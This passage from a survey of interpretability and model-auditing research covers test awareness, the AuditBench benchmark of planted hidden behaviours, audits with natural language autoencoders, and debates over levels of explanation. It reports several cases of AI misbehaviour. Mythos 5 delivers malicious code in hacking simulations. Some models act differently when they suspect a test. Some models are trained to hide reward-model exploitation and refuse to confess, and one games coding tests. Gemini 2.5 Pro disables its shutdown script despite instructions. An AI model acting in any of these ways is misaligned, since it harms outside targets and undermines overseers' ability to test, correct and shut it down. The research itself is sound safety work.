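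The replay also gave the model false information, a problem that activation edits avoid. The maintainer was in fact simulated, and a capable model might notice. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often.

### Simulated targets and tests of conduct

The incident and the blackmail scenario show that recognising a simulation can have opposite effects. A model may behave well if it represents the situation as a possible test of its conduct, but may attack its targets if it represents them as simulated parts of a hacking exercise. J-lens patterns such as "fake" and "fictional" are consistent with either case.

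Järviniemi and colleagues measured the two kinds of suspicion separately in 100 other simulated hacking tasks. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. In only 2% of runs, its reasoning raised the possibility that the task was an alignment test. When asked afterwards what the task was for, it identified the task as an alignment test 45% of the time.

The gap between 2% and 45% could be unspoken awareness, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that questioning the model can prompt it to combine clues it hadn't put together during the task, and that it may not answer honestly. They think descriptions of activations are less prone to both problems, though the verbalizer can make inferences of its own.

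An independent measure of test awareness would help researchers interpret results from newer models. Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while Opus 5.5 never did. These models also suspected that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the models have become better aligned or better at recognising tests. Measuring unspoken awareness would still not settle this, because a model that recognises a test might have behaved well anyway. Researchers would need to change that recognition, as in the experiment on Sonnet 4.5, and compare how the model behaves with and without the change.

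Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it is in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 had said that real people were part of a simulation.

### Finding planted behaviours

Test awareness is hard to study partly because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a behaviour in a model and measuring how often an investigator finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a large scale to compare auditing tools.

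Sheshadri and colleagues gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours each, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests or criticising proposals to regulate AI. They trained some models on chats in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model displayed it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of good answers alone or with confessions added as examples of what to avoid. The combinations give 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

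The investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. It ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tools were black-box ones, meaning that they used only the model's inputs and outputs:

| Black-box tool, added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
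|---|---|
| Completing text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Writing the opening words of the model's answer | 51.6% |

These figures are for "scaffolded" versions, in which another model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and gives the investigator the results. Without this help, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator often ignored them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it.

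White-box tools read or change activations. Sheshadri and colleagues tested SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. The average benefit of these five tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Training data for the behaviour | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
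|---|---|---|
| Documents | good answers only | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Chats | good answers only | both about 34% |
| Documents | good answers and confessions | 3.5 points lower |
| Chats | good answers and confessions | 3.8 points lower |

Training on documents may leave traces that are unusually easy to read. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple interpretability techniques recovered the training material of some such models. Document training also helped the black-box tools. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on more than 80% of runs with document-trained models, which had learned about their behaviour from similar text. On models trained with chats and confessions, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A company auditing a new model won't know which group the model most resembles.

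Reading activations also made a large difference in some cases, which the averages hide. With chat alone, the investigator found one document-trained model's hostility to AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. SAE features about governance and regulation led it to ask about AI policy, and it then found the hostility in eight runs. Activation oracles raised the count to 14, and two of the scaffolded black-box tools raised it to 15.

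No white-box tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, probably because the SAEs, logit lens and activation oracles read activations from 50 general prompts, and the behaviour depends on who the user is. When the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the clue it needed.

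Sometimes the activations contained a clue that the investigator failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. An SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce relevant evidence without helping an investigator reach the right conclusion.

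### A better result for natural language autoencoders

AuditBench came out in February 2026, three months before NLAs, and did not include them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on a different auditing task, where NLAs had a clearer advantage.

The audited model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, had been trained on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to the study, reward models gave such recipes higher scores. To win, an investigator had to discover the motive behind such habits. Anthropic reports that investigators without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had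 other interpretability tools.

| | Sheshadri and colleagues | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models under audit | 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B | one version of Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Investigator | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| What it must find | the hidden behaviour, in ten guesses | the motive behind many behaviours |
| Success without reading activations | 35.5% with chat, up to 58.0% with scaffolding | below 3% without training data |
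| Success with the best-suited activation tool | depends on how the model was trained | 12% to 15% |

The success rates are not comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty. The most important difference is what the investigators had to find. A behaviour appears in the output if someone asks the right question, so a tool that asks many varied questions has a good chance of finding it. A motive is harder to find this way. An investigator can see chocolate in a recipe and still not know that the model links chocolate to the biases of reward models. In successful runs, the investigator typically provoked a habit like this and then found NLA descriptions that labelled it a known reward-model bias.

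The results agree better on the outcome closest to AuditBench's. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours investigators found, but they helped investigators connect them to a common cause.

Some choices also favoured NLAs. Both parts of the NLA started as copies of the model under audit, which had already learned about the Oxford study. They could therefore recognise the idea even though their own training texts never mentioned it. An auditor with access to a model's weights could also start from copies. The researchers also read activations from a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not the general idea, and auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

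The result also depends on how much of the training data investigators can search. NLAs still helped investigators who could search all of it. But those who could search only the first stage of training, which contained the invented study, did well without NLAs and gained nothing from adding them. They often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately.

The model had also learned its biases partly from documents, and AuditBench found an average gain from white-box tools only in document-trained models. Testing NLAs on AuditBench's chat-trained models would show whether the NLAs' advantage extends to behaviours that a model learned from examples alone.

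## Views on which level an explanation belongs to

An auditor can discover what a model does without discovering why, and researchers disagree about what a good explanation of a network has to include. Much of the debate uses terms from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in his 1982 book *Vision* that pointing to the neurons involved in seeing doesn't explain how or why an animal sees.

### Marr's three levels

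Marr proposed three levels for describing any system that processes information. The *computational* level covers what problem the system solves and why. The *algorithmic* level covers how it represents information and what steps it takes. The *implementation* level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate the levels with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might work with decimal digits, starting from the ones and carrying, or with binary or even Roman numerals. At the implementation level, it might use gears or a silicon chip. Someone can know a good deal about the register without opening it. For example, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the total shouldn't depend on the order in which the cashier enters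 the items.

Marr's levels classify questions about a system, while analysing its inputs, features and behaviour provides evidence for answering them. One kind of evidence can help answer questions at several levels, so the levels don't match inputs, features and behaviour one to one.

Behaviour can be evidence about an algorithm. Ku and colleagues describe tests of vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The models reliably found an object that stood out by a single property, such as a red shape among green ones. When the target differed from the other objects only in its combination of properties, the models' accuracy fell as the number of other objects grew. A system that processes all the objects at once and confuses their properties would make such errors. The evidence is indirect, since other algorithms might produce the same pattern.

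Evidence from inputs can correct a mistake at the computational level. Heatmaps and edits showed that the horse classifier Lapuschkin and colleagues studied was partly solving the problem of finding a copyright tag, although it had seemed to be recognising horses. Shai and colleagues worked from the computational level towards the activations. They calculated the structure of the information an ideal predictor would need and then found that structure in the residual stream.

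### Where the boundaries go in a network

He and his colleagues want researchers to state which level each claim belongs to. "This model completes sentences grammatically" is a computational claim. "It finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and picks the verb to match" is an algorithmic claim. "These neurons encode the subject's number" is a claim about implementation. They say interpretability research has concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level.

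Deception illustrates the problem with this neglect. A computational account would define deception for an AI system and describe its function in the system's behaviour. An algorithmic account would cover how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and an implementation account would locate these representations. Tiwari and colleagues found features that affected Gemma's answers when they had told it to deceive. More work on the model's features would not settle whether a model that gives false answers on request is deceiving anyone, because that is a computational-level question.

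Ku and colleagues also recommend Marr's levels, as a way to bring methods from psychology and neuroscience to language models. But both groups draw the boundaries between levels differently from some other researchers, including Angelou (2025) in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

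| | Algorithmic level | Implementation level |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | representations and the steps that use them | neurons, layers and circuits |
| Ku and colleagues | processes inferred from behaviour | neurons, circuits and SAE features |
| Angelou | the training procedure and the trained model, including its circuits | chips and memory |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | the steps that an explanation has to match | matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them |

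Angelou calls Marr's three levels a "leaky abstraction" for language models and argues that anyone who draws a line between them has to justify it. Even the computational level is unclear, because a language model's goal could be to model relations in text, to follow instructions or to do whatever task the user has set. The scheme also doesn't rank the levels or show how facts at one level follow from facts at another. Angelou still considers it the most useful framework available. Ku and colleagues partly accept the objection, acknowledging that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Love (2015) had already questioned whether the levels separate neatly in the brain.

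Where researchers separate algorithm from implementation affects how many mechanisms they count. If circuits belong to the implementation level, two circuits with few connections in common can still run the same algorithm, which is how Bayat Makou and colleagues interpreted their word-copying circuits. If a circuit is itself the algorithm, two such circuits look like two different algorithms.

Confusing the levels can also make a true statement misleading. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly (2026) considers the common description of language models as pattern-matching engines defensible as an account of the training objective but incomplete as an account of the system that training produces. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, but it came to track the board, which can't be inferred from the objective alone.

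### Explanations that the network already contains

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a trained network contains explanations of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They reason that a network can handle new inputs only if it has learned regularities in its training data. A network that has learned a regularity has a shorter description of the data, much as an equation and a starting point can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. They conclude that the network's internal steps explain why it gives the answers it does.

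They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions:

- *Model-level*: the explanation is about the network itself, not the larger system of prompts, tools and sampling software around it.
- *Ontic*: it refers to things that are really in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: it follows the process from cause to effect without gaps.
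- *Falsifiable*: evidence could show it to be wrong.

They also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. It is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that the intermediate values s_i it predicts closely match the network's activations x_i at every layer i. Networks A and C from the earlier example both add two numbers. "Keep the numbers separate, then add them" is behaviourally faithful to both, but explanatorily faithful only to A, because C's one hidden unit already holds the sum.

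Anyone with a model's weights can record and alter every step of a run, so in one sense a complete explanation is always available. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the record would contain roughly 16 billion additions and multiplications per token. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare someone with this access to a physicist who can see and move every particle in the universe. The physicist would still have to work out why the weather behaves as it does.

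However, their definition doesn't obviously exclude the full record. The record concerns the network, refers to real activations, leaves no causal gaps and could turn out to be wrong, and its values match the activations perfectly. But it lacks compression that helps people understand, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat as essential to explanation. They add that compression alone isn't enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original data but no easier to understand.

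Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that how far to compress an explanation depends on who needs it. Someone who needs a safety guarantee requires more precision than someone who wants to steer the model roughly. People's starting concepts and their tools also matter. A researcher who uses an SAE, for example, has already assumed that features are sparse and linear. The programme also depends on a conjecture that they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. If it is false, a network could contain an explanation that nobody can use.

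Requiring explanations to be model-level leaves out much of what worries safety researchers. When Mythos 5 attacked a software project, it was using tools over a long task in which summaries replaced earlier parts of the conversation. A correct explanation of one next-token prediction could still omit the part of the system that mattered. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this limit and suggest that a separate field may need to study whole systems.

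### Starting from behaviour

On a behaviour-first view, what matters is the regularities in a system's behaviour, and a description of its internals is useful to the extent that it improves predictions of them. A well-known related idea is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which involves predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. For example, someone might predict a chess program's move by assuming that it wants to win.

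He and colleagues defend a milder version, in which researchers should study behaviour first but also need the other levels. Following Marr, they argue that anyone trying to understand flight should start with aerodynamics rather than feathers. They also point out that a complete map of the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain its behaviour.

The worm example is a good argument against expecting a wiring diagram alone to explain behaviour, but a weaker one against feature-level analysis, because researchers who patch or ablate a network study its parts while the whole network is running.

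A better argument for the behaviour-first approach is that it can produce surprising but correct predictions. Ku and colleagues describe work by McCoy and colleagues, who started from the fact that language models learn to predict text. Without needing to look at activations, they predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where how common the answer is should make no difference. When GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if it was 29. When it decoded a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% for likely sentences and 13% for unlikely strings of words.

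Behavioural methods can also reveal associations that don't appear in a model's answers to direct questions. When researchers asked GPT-4 whether women are poor managers, it responded with a warning against stereotyping, but when they asked it to pair words with the names Julia and Ben, it often paired "home" and "wedding" with Julia and "management" and "salary" with Ben.

Angelou notes that such explanations depend on how skilfully people write the prompts, and that a regularity is not guaranteed to hold in new conditions or later models.

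### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour can't settle whether a system is intelligent, even if someone could observe all of it. He imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. Each time the user types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line.

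Block imagined a machine that would reply as sensibly as a person but only by searching a list. He concluded that the programmers had done all the thinking and that the machine had none of the intelligence it seemed to show. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on the process that produces it. Someone who defines reasoning purely by behaviour has to accept that the machine reasons.

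Block's claim is about what intelligence is, so it needs only a machine that could exist in principle. The objection that nobody could build the machine therefore doesn't refute him, although the number of possible conversations does make it impractical. Even if only two words could sensibly come next at each point, a conversation of 1,000 words could go in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, or more than 10³⁰⁰, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

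The reply matters for real networks because a model's size and its ability to converse sensibly about new subjects together rule out Block's machine, which looks up whole conversations. They don't show which of the feasible methods the model uses. For instance, no one could tell from Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 whether it used schoolbook addition or the method that the attribution graph suggested.

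Block's argument also leaves part of the behaviour-first view unchallenged. Someone who only wants to predict outputs can treat systems that always behave alike as interchangeable, as with networks A and B. But researchers never observe every possible input, and two models that agree on all the tests may differ on other inputs. Knowledge of their internals could then improve predictions, which is the behaviour-first reason for studying internals.

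### The pragmatic view

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team recommends choosing a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then a "proxy task" that measures progress towards that goal on today's models. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, whether or not they involve examining the network's internals.

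Their main example of research that suffered from the lack of a proxy task is their own work on SAEs. For much of 2024, they measured progress by how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations using few features. They now say they learned little this way, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. They learned more once they used proxy tasks. For example, they had expected probes built from a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be largely false. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

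Another example involved no internal analysis. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a set of maths problems in a simulated terminal when it learned that requesting the next problem would get it shut down before it could finish the set. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, and they ended the investigation.

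The result with the changed prompt is good evidence that the conflict between instructions mattered. It doesn't rule out a tendency to protect the task that only an explicit order overrides, so "confused" is a slightly stronger description than the test supports. This distinction may not matter to someone who wants to know whether clear instructions can prevent the behaviour.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues also cite Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests. When a steering vector for awareness of being tested was subtracted, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They take this as proof that partial understanding can fix a broken evaluation. But as with the J-lens experiment on the same model, the 8% measures hidden misalignment only if the intervention didn't damage the model in other ways, and checking that requires knowing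 what the vector changes inside the network. So a practical result can depend on the kind of mechanistic question that Ayonrinde and Jaburi care about.

Proxy tasks can mislead too. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches models only when they openly write that they should lie. It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for such gaps. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a response to their article, objects that they don't explain how to notice when a proxy has stopped tracking the real goal.

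### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has shifted towards studying models at several levels of abstraction and doing work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and trace unwanted behaviour to its causes, and it continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

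One reason is that outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

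These reasons affect how the advice to try simple methods first applies. The shutdown investigation was quick because Gemini's reasoning made the conflict fairly obvious. If a model solved the same problem without writing out its reasoning, the researchers could still vary the prompt, but they would have fewer clues about what to vary. Reading activations might then be the simplest method that works.

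### Different questions and real disagreements

Some of these views compete less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. The training objective can explain why GPT-4 counted less accurately when the answer was 29 than when it was 30, and a circuit could explain how it arrived at a wrong count. Similarly, the DeepMind team asked whether Gemini's behaviour was a sign of misalignment, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi would ask which steps inside the network led from the prompt to the command that disabled the script.

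The disagreement over whether the lookup machine reasons is real, and no further test of its outputs could resolve it. It has little effect on how people should test existing models, because both sides have reason to study a model's internals when the available tests cover only some of the situations that matter.

The disagreement with the largest practical consequences is about how much of a network people can understand with reasonable effort. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a debate between the pragmatic approach and an "ambitious" one, which aims for full understanding from the bottom up, and argues that each gets something right and misses something. Nanda, Engels and colleagues think that near-complete reverse-engineering is still far off and that most additional effort should go elsewhere because advanced AI may arrive soon, though they don't claim that the ambitious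 goal is impossible.

Cammarata (2026), a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In one well-known image network, almost no neurons in the last layer seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. About 90% of these units had one main function, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. If Cammarata is right, researchers could study a network's own neurons without first training an SAE.

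Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on where one sets the threshold for "one thing". The percentages also don't show that the labels predict what the neurons do to the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions of Llama neurons could predict the neurons' activations well, but their effects on the output hardly better than chance. A stronger test would be to use the neurons' labels and connections to predict how a model will respond to inputs and interventions that weren't used to produce the labels. The pragmatists could accept such a test as a proxy task, since they count new, falsifiable predictions as a measure of understanding.
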